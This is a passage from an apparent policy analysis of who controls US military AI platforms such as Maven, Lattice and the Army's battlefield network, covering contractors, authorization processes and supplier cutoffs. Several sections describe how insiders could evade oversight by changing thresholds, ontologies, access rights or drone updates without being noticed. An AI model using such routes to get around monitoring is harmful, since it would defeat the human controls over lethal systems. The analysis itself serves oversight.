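The number of users is a better measure of the office's reach. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026. By September 22 it had over 100,000, a senior Pentagon official said in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. The Iran war drove much of the growth. Since October 1, Marine Corps units at every level have been able to obtain accounts, according to Vincent (2026), *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*.

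Maven is also replacing older tools. Cameron Stanley, the office's chief, has said that it replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analyzing military data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). It now handles logistics, readiness and budgeting data as well as targets, according to Edwards (2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Once the older systems are gone, a commander who loses access to Maven will have fewer alternatives, so an administrator who can suspend accounts will have more power.

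Through its Agent Network project, the CDAO aims to have software do more of the staff's work by putting AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, into command systems such as Maven. It planned to deploy the first targeting agents with Indo-Pacific Command, the US headquarters for Asia and the Pacific, within the project's first year. Whoever configures these agents would help decide which options reach the commander.

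### The software factories

Most military programmers work for the services, not the CDAO. In 2022 the Pentagon's software strategy counted 29 software factories.

The best-known military software unit is Kessel Run, an Air Force team in Boston that grew out of a visit to an air operations center in Qatar, where the visitors found planners matching tanker aircraft to fighters on a whiteboard. Airmen and programmers from the company Pivotal built a digital replacement within months. In 2017 the Air Force canceled a much larger, long-delayed contract to modernize its operations centers, and Kessel Run took over much of the work. The engineers changed what the Air Force bought and how planners did their jobs, but the planners still chose the missions.

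| Unit | Service | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Kessel Run | Air Force | Planning software for air operations centers |
| Platform One | Air Force | Shared development tools and Iron Bank, a library of vetted software components |
| Army Software Factory | Army | Training soldiers to build applications for their own service |
| The Forge | Navy | Software for ship combat systems |
| Marine Corps Software Factory | Marine Corps | Training Marines to build applications |

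Platform One may have the widest influence, because programs across the department build on its components. If Platform One withdrew a component, every program that used it would have to find a substitute or accept the risk of keeping it. If someone slipped a flaw into a component, many systems could inherit it. The Army Software Factory, which opened in Austin in 2021, has less leverage over other units. Its soldiers learn to design and write applications before the Army moves them to other posts.

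Some engineers also work directly with operational staffs. During the Iran war, technologists who joined the staff of Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies, prototyped dozens of applications (Vincent 2026, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*). An engineer in that position can shape how a staff works without waiting for a large program. But an operator who dislikes a prototype can stop using it, which is much harder with a platform the whole command depends on.

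### How code reaches a live system

A programmer's change normally goes through a pipeline, a series of automated steps that build the software, test it and scan it for known flaws. Another developer reviews the change. The team then installs the new version on a test system and, if it works, on the live one. For classified networks, someone also has to move the software across a controlled gateway.

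Before a system goes live, it also needs an authority to operate, which is a signed decision that the risk of running the system is acceptable. An authorizing official, a senior government employee appointed by a service or agency, makes this decision. A contractor can prepare the evidence but cannot sign. The official may approve the system, attach conditions, refuse it, or later withdraw approval. A commander who wants the software sooner can press the official or ask a superior to intervene, but command alone does not confer the power to sign.

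This review is mostly about cybersecurity. An authorizing official asks whether an intruder could break in or data could leak, and might approve a platform without considering whether its targeting threshold was too low. The senior review under Directive 3000.09 does not address the threshold either, because it does not cover Maven.

A conventional authorization lasts up to three years and covers a known version of the system, so a significant change triggers another review. Under continuous authorization, the official approves the pipeline and the team that runs it, and later changes can go live without a new signature if they pass the pipeline's checks. Kessel Run obtained the department's first such approval in 2018. A Pentagon memo of February 2022 made approval conditional on constant monitoring of security controls, active defense against attackers, and a secure development process.

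With continuous authorization, a team that releases ten updates a week could put out about 520 a year on one standing decision. This speed is valuable in war, when waiting months for approval could leave troops with software known to be faulty. But continuous authorization also moves the decision about each change from the authorizing official to the people who run the pipeline. The official can still revoke the authorization, but only after learning that something is wrong. Anyone who controlled both the pipeline and the monitoring could alter a system for some time before the official had reason to act.

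AI coding tools add to this problem because they let a small team produce more code than its members can easily read. On August 31, 2026, Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, signed an instruction on "Accelerated Mission Software", which took effect on September 8. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, describes its main rules:

- Developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified and put it through the same reviews and security tests as code that people write.
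- A person must review and approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to security or safety.
- Developers remain accountable for the code, whichever tool wrote it.
- Teams must keep a record of the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software.
- Staff may not enter non-public military code into AI services that the Pentagon has not approved.

The instruction encourages the use of AI, which allows faster development, while keeping a named person responsible. The record of models could help investigators trace a flaw to the tool that introduced it. Much will depend on how program offices define "critical". Changing a targeting threshold could affect who dies, but an office might treat it as a routine setting. The rules for AI-generated code also would not apply if an engineer made that change by hand.

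### Where engineers have leverage

Advana shows how much the Pentagon can depend on a small technical staff. It began in 2021 as an accounting tool, and by 2023 more than 72,000 users relied on it for logistics, finance and readiness data. In June 2024 the CDAO paused new development to repair the platform's architecture. After the staff cuts of 2025, upgrades slipped repeatedly and the Pentagon put a planned $15 billion contract for outside help on hold, according to Defense One's *Pentagon reductions set back critical AI-data platform* (2025). Officials said some offices had begun to keep their data to themselves again and might go back to exchanging it by phone and email.

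An anonymous official said that contracted staff had been cut by 80 percent and that staff turnover was nearly 60 percent. The Pentagon called claims of dysfunction "unfounded", and a person familiar with the matter attributed the contractor reductions to normal contract transitions. Even if the official's numbers are too high, the case suggests that losing a few people who understand a system can slow a large organization. It also shows that their influence is limited, because their importance did not protect their jobs.

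Control over data could be a subtler form of power. The War Data Platform, which replaced Advana, supplies data to the CDAO's AI tools. Its engineers can affect what a commander sees by connecting a source, leaving it out or labeling it badly. Stanley has also said that his office develops algorithms and sends them to the force, but that operational units then rework the process to suit themselves.

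Control over accounts is less centralized than control over the platform. Marine headquarters that serve a regional command get their Maven accounts through that command, and the Marines have told their units to name a lead official for the system. An engineer at the CDAO might be able to suspend everyone's access, but the operational chain of command makes many of the day-to-day decisions about who gets it. A plotter who wanted to exclude loyal officers quietly would probably need help from local account managers as well as central administrators.

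### Why they are not an independent power

The engineers' superiors can reorganize them with a memo. Feinberg moved the CDAO under Michael with immediate effect, and the Pentagon abolished its technology directorate without a public fight. Political appointees also choose the CDAO's leaders, several of whom came from its suppliers. Stanley worked at Amazon Web Services, and two of the deputies on the old *Leadership* page had worked at Palantir. These ties make it harder to treat the CDAO and its contractors as separate groups, but they don't show that the leaders favor their former employers, and people who know the technology are hard to find elsewhere.

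Staff losses extend beyond the CDAO. Leaders of three large Air Force acquisition organizations said they were struggling with the departure of senior and experienced civilians, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Major Acquisition Programs Have Lost ‘Substantial’ Talent, Leaders Say*. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, found in *DOD Should Assess Lessons Learned to Better Understand Reduction Impacts* (2026) that 22 of 40 defense organizations had planned civilian cuts in at least one year from fiscal 2023 to 2025. The planned cuts ranged from 0.1 to 9.8 percent of an organization's workforce, and the fiscal 2026 budget request contained more. The audit covers all civilian jobs, so it cannot show how many of the people leaving could maintain a military platform.

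Military careers reward movement between posts, which creates a further problem for uniformed engineers. An officer who leaves after two or three years may never learn a large platform well enough to run it without the contractor. Nicolas Chaillan, the Air Force's first chief software officer, resigned in 2021 complaining of poor funding and support. He also objected to putting majors and lieutenant colonels with no experience in the field in charge of systems for millions of users.

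Maven is a clear example of this dependence. The Marine Corps describes it as government-owned and contractor-operated, while Stanley has called it Palantir's "software-as-a-service product". Under either description, the military's engineers share the work of running the system with a company, and in some areas they may only supervise that work.

Commanders also have the stronger position in an open dispute. Feinberg's memo allowed Michael's office to change the timetable for transferring Maven if any step would harm service to the forces. Any engineer who wanted to take Maven offline during a war would face the same priority on uninterrupted service. Officials bypassed data warnings before the Minab strike, which shows that a technical safeguard achieves little when the people in charge can ignore it.

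The engineers have more power when they act unnoticed than when they openly refuse an order. A superior can dismiss an administrator who refuses, but may not notice one who changes a threshold or grants an extra permission. Code review, separate monitoring and access logs reduce that risk if different people control them. The number of engineers who can change Maven's live system on their own is not public, and it would matter more to a coup plotter than the size of the CDAO's budget.

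### Have engineers blocked an operation?

No published case shows American military engineers, uniformed or civilian, blocking a strike or forcing a commander to carry one out. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because such disputes would usually be classified. Israel's Unit 8200, an intelligence unit that builds targeting tools, may be a better place to look for engineers with operational influence.

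The closest American case concerns a prototype battlefield command network from Anduril, Palantir and other companies. In September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army's chief technology officer, warned in a memo that the Army could not control who saw what on the network or verify that the software was secure, and should treat it as "very high risk". When the memo became public in October, Army officials said that they had already dealt with the problems. Chiulli's warning seems to have led to repairs, but the program went ahead with the same contractors.

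## Contractors that build and maintain the systems

Public money funded the development of the Maven Smart System, but Palantir owns it and the US military pays for licenses to use it. In *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, Toh and Mullins (2026) call this renting and argue that it leaves the armed forces with limited capacity to oversee the models and data pipelines that guide their operations.

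Neither Palantir nor Anduril has the authority to order a strike. But their engineers build and repair parts of military systems that most commanders never look at, and some of those parts determine which targets appear, who can log in and what a drone does next. How much control this gives a company depends on how the software works and whether anyone in the military would notice a change to it.

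### How Maven works

Radar tracks, satellite photographs and intercepted phone calls arrive in different formats, so Maven first has to make them comparable. Programs called pipelines convert the data, attach times and places, and determine whether two detections a hundred meters apart are the same truck. According to CSIS, Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. Maven is popular largely because it saves time, which is also why units would find it hard to give up.

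The ontology then defines what the data represent. In Palantir's software it consists of object types (such as "launcher" or "brigade"), their properties, the links between them, and the actions users may take. One action might be "nominate as target", with rules about who may do it and what they must enter. Changing the ontology can therefore change a unit's procedures as well as its vocabulary.

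Palantir sells Foundry, which combines data, and Gotham, which helps defense customers identify targets and choose forces to strike them, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026). The study comes from the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University that also campaigns for tighter rules on military AI.

Many of Maven's detections come from vision models made elsewhere, and analysts can confirm or reject the models' labels. Toh and Ayoub cite a 2024 Bloomberg report that the models correctly identified a tank about 60 percent of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30 percent in snow, while soldiers did so 84 percent of the time. Those figures predate today's models, but they show why the analysts' check matters.

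Language models work through another Palantir layer, the Artificial Intelligence Platform. One of its tools, Maven Logic, lets people build and release language-model functions without writing code. A staff officer could make one that ranks the threats in incoming reports. Many people besides Palantir's engineers may therefore be able to change what Maven shows, and a central office might not notice a badly designed function until people relied on it.

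At a Palantir event in March 2026, Cameron Stanley showed that a user can go from detecting a target to issuing an order without leaving Maven. An engineer who altered how the platform ranks weapons could change which one it recommends first, though planners who know those weapons might find the recommendation odd.

Maven also affects what allies see. A tool called Machine-Assisted Disclosure tracks the rules on sharing intelligence with foreign partners and automatically sends out whatever they allow. An ally could not easily tell if something was missing.

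Palantir's deployment product, Apollo, can install new software versions on many separate networks, including ones not connected to the internet. It also lets the people who manage a network decide when to accept an update. Maven probably uses Apollo or something like it, but the public record does not show whether a government official or a Palantir employee decides when Maven accepts updates.

### How Lattice works

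Anduril first used Lattice in surveillance towers on the US-Mexico border, where the software picks out people and vehicles in camera footage and alerts Border Patrol agents. More than 300 towers now use it. Anduril's drones rely on the same software to communicate with each other and their operators, track targets and make defensive maneuvers.

Lattice represents each thing it tracks as an "entity", which might be a friendly drone, a truck or an unidentified aircraft, and shares these entities among the devices on its network. A user or a program can send a drone a task, such as following a particular truck. Software on the drone accepts the task, carries it out and reports back. A change to Lattice can therefore affect what a drone does after people have made a decision, whereas a change to Maven mostly affects what they see beforehand.

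TITAN, a vehicle-mounted Army intelligence station that Palantir builds with Anduril, shows how the two companies' products fit together. Its AI combines satellite imagery with intercepted signals and proposes targets, an analyst approves or rejects each one, and Anduril's Lattice sends the approved targets to units that can strike them. *Army's TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes an Army product manager who said the analyst would always be the approving authority. The same officer said the human would be "on the loop", a term for systems that run by themselves but let a person intervene.

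An analyst who does nothing stops a target if targets need approval, but lets it through if targets go forward unless somebody objects. One software setting could determine which rule applies, so whoever controls that setting influences every target the station passes on, even though a commander must still decide whether to fire.

Lattice is also the core of Next Generation Command and Control, the Army's new battlefield network. Breaking Defense reported that in June 2026 the Army chose Anduril, with Palantir, to supply the network's data layer, which will combine Lattice and Foundry. More than 40 applications from over 60 vendors connect to it, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026).

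The table gives the likely position for both systems. Actual permissions differ between units, and many are secret.

| Part | Who could change it in Maven | Who could change it in Lattice | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data intake | Palantir and military data engineers | Anduril, Army data staff and makers of connected sensors | Analysts who know the area, and the owner of a missing feed |
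| Ontology | Palantir engineers, and military staff with editing rights | Anduril, and developers who add types of entity or task | Few people, unless somebody reads the change log |
| Model outputs | Model suppliers, and users who set filters | Anduril, for models on its own drones and towers | Testers, and analysts who check the labels |
| Tasking | Palantir for the rankings, military staffs for the approval steps | Anduril for how its drones carry out tasks, units for who may send them | Planners who get odd recommendations, and operators who watch the drone |
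| Updates | Palantir writes them, and the Pentagon authorizes the system | Anduril and other vendors write them, and the Army scans them | Testers beforehand, users afterward |
| Access control | Government administrators, and any Palantir staff with the same rights | Army network staff, and any Anduril staff with the same rights | Users who lose access, but hardly anyone when a user gains it |
| Company engineers with units | Palantir, within its contract | Anduril, within its contract | The soldiers who work beside them |

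During a Navy exercise off California, drone boats from BlackSea Technologies that used Lattice proved so hard to coordinate and maneuver that the Navy ordered a safety stand-down. Toh and Ayoub attribute the trouble to a mismatch between BlackSea's and Anduril's software, which Anduril said it later fixed. Everyone present could see this problem, but a quiet change to a definition or an extra account with administrator rights would have no visible effect.

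Company engineers also make changes at the military's request. Soldiers testing the Army network give feedback so that vendors can make "in-stride improvements", according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders*. One early version made troops type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles, and commanders pressed the vendors to redesign the log-in process. The commanders got the change, which suggests that they have real influence over the product, but the vendors' employees rebuilt the system that controls access to the network.

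### Who defines a threat

David Kamien (March 2026) argued in *The U.S. Military Risks Letting Contractors Define How It Sees the Battlefield* that the Pentagon has let vendors own the definitions of "threat", "readiness" and "escalation" inside its command platforms, and that vendors can change them without notice. Kamien founded and runs Mind-Alliance Systems, which sells intelligence and wargaming services to national security clients, and he disclosed a stake in the outcome of defense contracts.

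Kamien argues that engineers' labels become doctrine in practice without a doctrine board's approval. An engineer decides what pattern of troop movements counts as preparation for a crisis, the platform applies the label, and staff officers repeat it in briefings. In his experience, most senior leaders assume that the categories come from published doctrine, and few have ever seen the ontology that defines them.

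Kamien gives the example of a warning threshold tuned to one region and one adversary. When a different adversary moves its forces, an experienced analyst recognizes preparation for an attack, but the platform still shows green. Because the vendor owns the threshold's definition, the analyst cannot show the commander where the software's assumptions went wrong. Kamien argues that AI coding tools make this worse, because an assistant tidying a program may merge two thresholds that differed for a military reason.

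US law already requires major weapons programs to follow a "modular open systems approach". Programs must use standard, documented interfaces so that one company's component can exchange data with another's. But the requirement doesn't standardize what the data means. Suppose two platforms both transmit a field that reads "unit ready", but one applies the label when 80 percent of a unit's vehicles work and the other when 60 percent do. The platforms can exchange the message and both vendors comply with the law, but a commander who combines the two feeds gets a wrong count of usable units.

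The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 began to address this by creating a structure for governing ontologies under the department's chief data officer, who is to set baseline standards. Kamien calls the effort nascent and writes that it does not yet cover the command platforms that need it most. He wants a joint board of operators, intelligence officers, engineers and outside scholars with authority to inspect vendors' ontologies, approve thresholds and require a reversible record of every change.

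Kamien anticipates the objection that program offices already have configuration boards, which review changes to their systems. He answers that each board oversees one platform, so three programs can define "readiness" in three ways and no office is responsible for the difference. This is a convincing argument about inconsistency between programs, but a board could still stop a vendor from secretly changing a definition on the platform it oversees, which is the most important danger for control.

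The article is weaker on evidence of what vendors have done. Kamien quotes no contract clause and documents no case in which a company changed a military definition without permission. Palantir's ontology software also includes an editor that customers can use, so a company might own the product while military staff write many of the definitions. Kamien's test allows for this. He asks whether an organization understands its definitions, can tell when events no longer fit them, and can change them at will, and whether the definitions represent the data faithfully. The answers probably differ between a headquarters with its own data engineers and one that leaves the work to Palantir.

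He also proposes an expiry date for important labels. A building marked "military facility" would need fresh confirmation before it could enter an operational workflow. In the Minab school strike, officials reportedly bypassed alerts that the intelligence was out of date. An expiry date would have helped only if those officials could not bypass it too, and the people who maintain the ontology would decide whether they could.

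### What the companies and the Pentagon reply

Palantir calls its software "model-agnostic", meaning that customers can choose among language models, and advertises that Maven can take in detections from other companies' AI. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has admitted that the department depended on a single AI vendor, Anthropic, with which it was by then in dispute. He promised that the department would never again be "single-threaded" with any one model. Officials say the Army network's open architecture lets any supplier provide later upgrades, The Washington Times (2025) reported.

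These replies deal with the parts that plug into a platform. The Pentagon could replace one language model with another and still depend on Palantir just as much, because the pipelines, ontology and user accounts would stay in place. Likewise, the Army can drop any of its 40 applications more easily than the data layer that connects them. Lockheed Martin, the obvious replacement for Anduril, had been testing a rival version of the network with another Army division. When the Army picked Anduril, it reassigned Lockheed to help implement Anduril's product, according to DefenseScoop (2026).

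When DefenseScoop asked how moving the Maven platform to a new program office might affect operations, Palantir referred the questions to the Pentagon, which declined to answer on security grounds. Emelia Probasco, a Georgetown researcher and former naval officer, thinks Maven is spreading because people like it, a simpler explanation than dependence.

### The Army's warning about its own network

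Gabriele Chiulli, the official responsible for authorizing the Army's network prototype, signed his critical memo on September 5, 2025. Anduril had won a $100 million award that summer to build the prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies. The Army's announcement, *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award*, described the work as co-development with industry.

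BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) reports that Chiulli found any authorized user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or need to know. Chiulli also found that the system kept no log of what users did. The companies had installed outside applications that the Army had not assessed. One contained 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws awaiting review. Chiulli thought an adversary could well gain lasting, undetected access.

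He blamed haste as well as engineering, complaining of "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight (Pomerleau, *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*).

Anduril replied that the memo was an outdated snapshot and that it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. That may be true, but it does not address the findings about other vendors' applications or the access rules. Leonel Garciga, then the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, called the memo part of a process for sorting and reducing risks. Collins (2025) reported that the Army had worked with the developer to fix the problems.

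The memo described weaknesses in an early prototype, and the published accounts mention no actual break-in. The missing log matters for control because without it almost no one could have noticed misuse, and the Army could not have told whether a soldier, a contractor or a spy had been reading a division's plans.

Security looked much better by August 2026. Every application now goes through code scans and a technical review before it joins the network, and the Army has excluded vendors that could not meet its requirements. Axios reported that in a recent test, monitoring software detected unusual behavior in one application and automatically quarantined it. This is good security practice, but it also lets the people who configure the monitoring software remove a tool from a commander's screen during a battle. Some soldiers at the exercise lost access to parts of the network because of connection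 problems, and some kept whiteboard maps as backup. Chiulli does not seem to have suffered for his warning. The U.S. Army website has since listed him as acting chief information officer, the job Garciga used to hold.

### What the contracts are worth

The newest large award went to Anduril in October 2026. The contract, worth up to $1.8 billion over five years, is to extend the battlefield network beyond the divisions that tested it. Lawrence (2026), in *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*, names I Corps, a large Army headquarters, as the first recipient. The firm commitment is much smaller than $1.8 billion. The base period is worth $162.8 million, according to McMiler (2026) in *Anduril Lands Up to $1.8B Army NGC2 Fielding Contract*.

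Two months earlier, on August 4, deputy secretary Steve Feinberg had signed a one-page memo titled "Funding Palantir". It directs officials to provide up to $243.9 million for the company's services through March 2027 and to look for money to continue them until the end of 2028. Feinberg wrote that Palantir was helping the department and its main contractors understand delays in making and maintaining critical munitions. Vincent (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo* that he did not name the products or the budget accounts that would pay for them. An unnamed official told Vincent that such memos are routine and "not exclusive to any single vendor", but declined to give an example involving another company.

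| Agreement | Maximum value | Details | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army agreement with Palantir, 2025 | $10 billion over 10 years | Replaced 75 separate contracts and includes Maven licenses | Toh and Ayoub |
| Maven contract with Palantir, 2024 | Nearly $1.3 billion through 2029 | Raised from $480 million in May 2025 | DefenseScoop |
| "Funding Palantir" memo, August 2026 | $243.9 million through March 2027 | Products not named | Vincent |
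| TITAN production orders, September 2026 | $127 million for Palantir, $65 million for Anduril | Eight more stations over 18 months | Lawrence |
| Army agreement with Anduril, 2026 | $20 billion over 10 years | Includes the network's data layer | DefenseScoop |
| Network fielding by Anduril, October 2026 | $1.8 billion over five years | Starts with I Corps | Lawrence |

These maximums cannot be added together because some agreements overlap. For example, the Pentagon has been moving its Maven contracts into the Army's $10 billion agreement. The Pentagon also does not have to spend the maximum. Toh and Ayoub's March 2026 contract table shows only $71 million obligated under the Army agreement. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon has asked Congress for $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system for coordinating strikes, and the Army wants $4 billion for its network.

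### Influence in Washington

Palantir and Anduril are still much smaller than the traditional arms makers, but they are growing fast. In fiscal 2025, Palantir received $903 million in defense revenue and Anduril $912 million, compared with $76 billion for Lockheed Martin, by the Brennan Center's count. In a typical year between 2016 and 2025, Palantir's defense revenue rose by 54 percent and Anduril's by 143 percent.

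Lobbying spending shows a similar pattern. In 2025, Palantir spent $4.4 million, roughly double its 2020 level, and Anduril spent $1.7 million, roughly triple its 2020 level. Lockheed spent $11.7 million. *The rise of the military-technology complex*, published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, looked at a different group of nine AI companies with Pentagon business and found that their defense lobbying had grown from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. Campaign contributions from those companies and their employees to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy rose by about 60 percent between 2022 and 2024.

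Toh and Ayoub consider the industry's role in making policy at least as important as its money. Michael Obadal, a former senior director at Anduril, became under secretary of the Army in September 2025, responsible for its business operations and acquisition strategy. He said he would give up his remaining Anduril stock and recuse himself from most matters that affect the company. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, is now a lieutenant colonel in an Army Reserve unit for technology executives. The Army says the unit's members advise on AI and have no part in its contracts.

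These ties could help a company win contracts or loosen testing rules. They also weaken one of the checks on contractors, because officials who came from the industry, or may return to it, help decide how closely to supervise them. The ties do not prove favoritism or put a company in charge of any troops, and Sankar's position is advisory despite his rank.

### Lock-in is different from command

Vendor lock-in gives a supplier bargaining power. To replace Palantir, the Pentagon would have to reconnect Maven's data sources, rewrite the definitions, retrain the users and obtain new security approvals. It would probably have to run both systems during the switch. A supplier that is this hard to replace can ask for more money or refuse to add a feature, and its customer may give way.

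The government has also given up some of the information it would need to resist. Toh and Ayoub report that the Pentagon bought Maven licenses under rules for commercial products, which exempt the seller from certifying its costs. The Army network began under an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible contract that can let companies keep more rights to technology the government paid them to develop.

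None of this lets a company command a weapon. An order takes effect only if it arrives over a network the weapon is configured to trust, carries credentials the weapon accepts, and is approved by any person who must release it. Palantir's bargaining power does not give it that network access, those credentials, or that approval. Small Wars Journal's *Epistemic Delegation* (2026) makes the related argument that private firms increasingly shape what military users see and treat as urgent, while soldiers and governments still decide whether to use force.

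Technical access is more dangerous than a strong contract. A company engineer with administrator rights might insert a false target or move a real one up the rankings. If the analysts missed the change, a pilot could carry out a strike that the engineer had in effect chosen, while everyone in the chain of command believed the order was proper. This might work once or twice, but it would be a poor way to run a whole force, because each false target would have to fool a new set of people, and investigators would start looking for the cause after the first bad strike.

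Uncrewed weapons eliminate the need for some of those people. Anduril writes both the network software and the software on its drones, so a malicious update could in principle change the tasks a drone receives and how it responds to them. The plotters would still have to get the update past other engineers and the military's tests, then keep operators from noticing or intervening. They would also need armed drones in the right place, which soldiers normally supply. No public evidence shows that anyone at either company has tried this.

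Lock-in makes such an attempt harder to catch, because a customer that relies on a supplier for maintenance often relies on it for information too. In 2022 the Defense Innovation Unit reviewed how its vendors were following its guidelines on responsible AI. Some had left out basic details of how their algorithms worked, and the unit concluded that the department was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor". The Pentagon has also hired Scale AI, which sells it language models, to develop a framework for testing such models.

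The Pentagon is trying to regain control of one part of these systems, the data centers that run them. It has asked Congress to fund "AI Arsenal", a program of secure data centers that the government would own and contractors would operate, according to Harper. Owning the buildings and machines would make it harder for a hosting company to switch off a military system, but it would not help the Pentagon learn what the software running on those machines does.

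## When a company refuses or cuts off service

Companies have several times refused to work for a military or withdrawn a service it already used. These disputes show what a supplier can stop and how quickly the military finds an alternative.

Google was an early contractor on Project Maven, supplying software that picked out vehicles and people in drone footage. In 2018 about 4,000 of its employees signed a letter protesting the work. That June Google told its staff it would not renew the contract, which still had nine months to run, and soon afterward published principles that ruled out building weapons. Other companies took over the work, and Maven kept growing. The protest changed who built the software but doesn't seem to have delayed it much. Google dropped its pledge not to build weapons in February 2025.

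### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine had far less time to adjust when it ran into the limits of Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. SpaceX switched on the service in Ukraine within days of Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Ukrainian troops soon relied on it to fly drones and direct artillery, and no other network could have replaced it quickly.

In the most famous case, Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request in September 2022 to turn on Starlink coverage near Crimea for a sea drone attack on the Russian fleet at Sevastopol. People often describe this as a shutdown. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk first stated that he had ordered engineers to cut coverage as the drones approached, but Isaacson then corrected the account, saying that coverage was already off. Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. He later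 added that US sanctions barred the company from serving Crimea without the government's permission.

A second episode is more serious and still contested. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered a real shutdown around the end of September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in the south. Three people familiar with the order said he told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas that included part of the Kherson region. At least 100 terminals lost service. Drones lost their connections, artillery units struggled to aim, and an attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav stalled, though Ukraine retook the town that autumn. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Some outages that autumn also have an innocent explanation. SpaceX limited coverage by area to keep Russian troops from using it, so Ukrainian units that advanced quickly could move beyond the area with service.

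In February 2023, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, publicly acknowledged a narrower restriction. She said the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink to control drones because it had never meant the service to be used as a weapon.

Two later changes took some of these decisions away from Musk. In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had contracted with SpaceX to provide Starlink in Ukraine, and Isaacson wrote that the company had sold the US military control over some of the equipment. In February 2026, SpaceX and Ukraine's defense ministry began to allow only registered terminals to work in the country, and many Russian troops who had been using smuggled terminals lost their connections. Ukraine now helps decide which terminals work, but SpaceX still runs the satellites.

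If the Reuters account is right, one businessman with no military office disrupted an offensive by giving his staff a single instruction. He could do so because the service was irreplaceable and the instruction took effect during a battle, but he could not have made a Ukrainian unit attack.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In 2025 Microsoft withdrew some services from Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. On August 6 the Guardian, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, reported that the unit was storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Microsoft's terms forbid customers to use its services for mass surveillance of civilians. The company opened a review, and about seven weeks after the report, on September 25, its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled some cloud storage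 and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry.

Smith said Microsoft had relied on its own business records for the review and had not opened the customer's files. The records showed storage use in the Netherlands and use of AI services, which supported parts of the reporting. Microsoft has much less information when a customer runs its software outside Microsoft's cloud. In May 2025, after an earlier review found no evidence of misuse in Gaza, the company had said it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

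The Guardian's sources said that the unit moved the recordings out of the Dutch data center within days of the August report and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. An Israeli official said the cutoff did not harm the military's operations. An official would say that in any case, but the seven weeks between the report and the cutoff were ample time to copy the data. Microsoft also kept its other contracts with the Israeli military. Its decision made it harder to continue one surveillance program but gave the company no say over what the unit did next.

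### Anthropic's two restrictions

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is much better documented, because it led to two court rulings in 2026. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through partner companies' platforms.

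Anthropic allowed these users to do more than its commercial customers could, including analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but only by contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude Gov and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

In fall 2025 Anthropic and the Defense Department began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and allow "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop those two.

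The Pentagon argued that the law and the chain of command, not a supplier, should determine how the military uses its tools. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied any plan to violate Anthropic's limits. He said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD.

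Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also thought that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it disagreed. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in its appeal, accepted that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms.

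An "any lawful use" clause lets the Pentagon's lawyers decide, at least at first, what the supplier has agreed to. US policy permits some autonomous weapons after senior review, so the clause would cover them. A supplier could still object to an illegal use, but it would have to learn about the use first.

The Pentagon's stronger complaint came from a meeting on December 4, 2025. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders told him that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its restrictions. He described this as an "approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational role beyond the restrictions themselves. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a company that grants exceptions by phone would be deciding on particular operations even if it had offered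 the call as a concession.

### The Venezuela query and the designation

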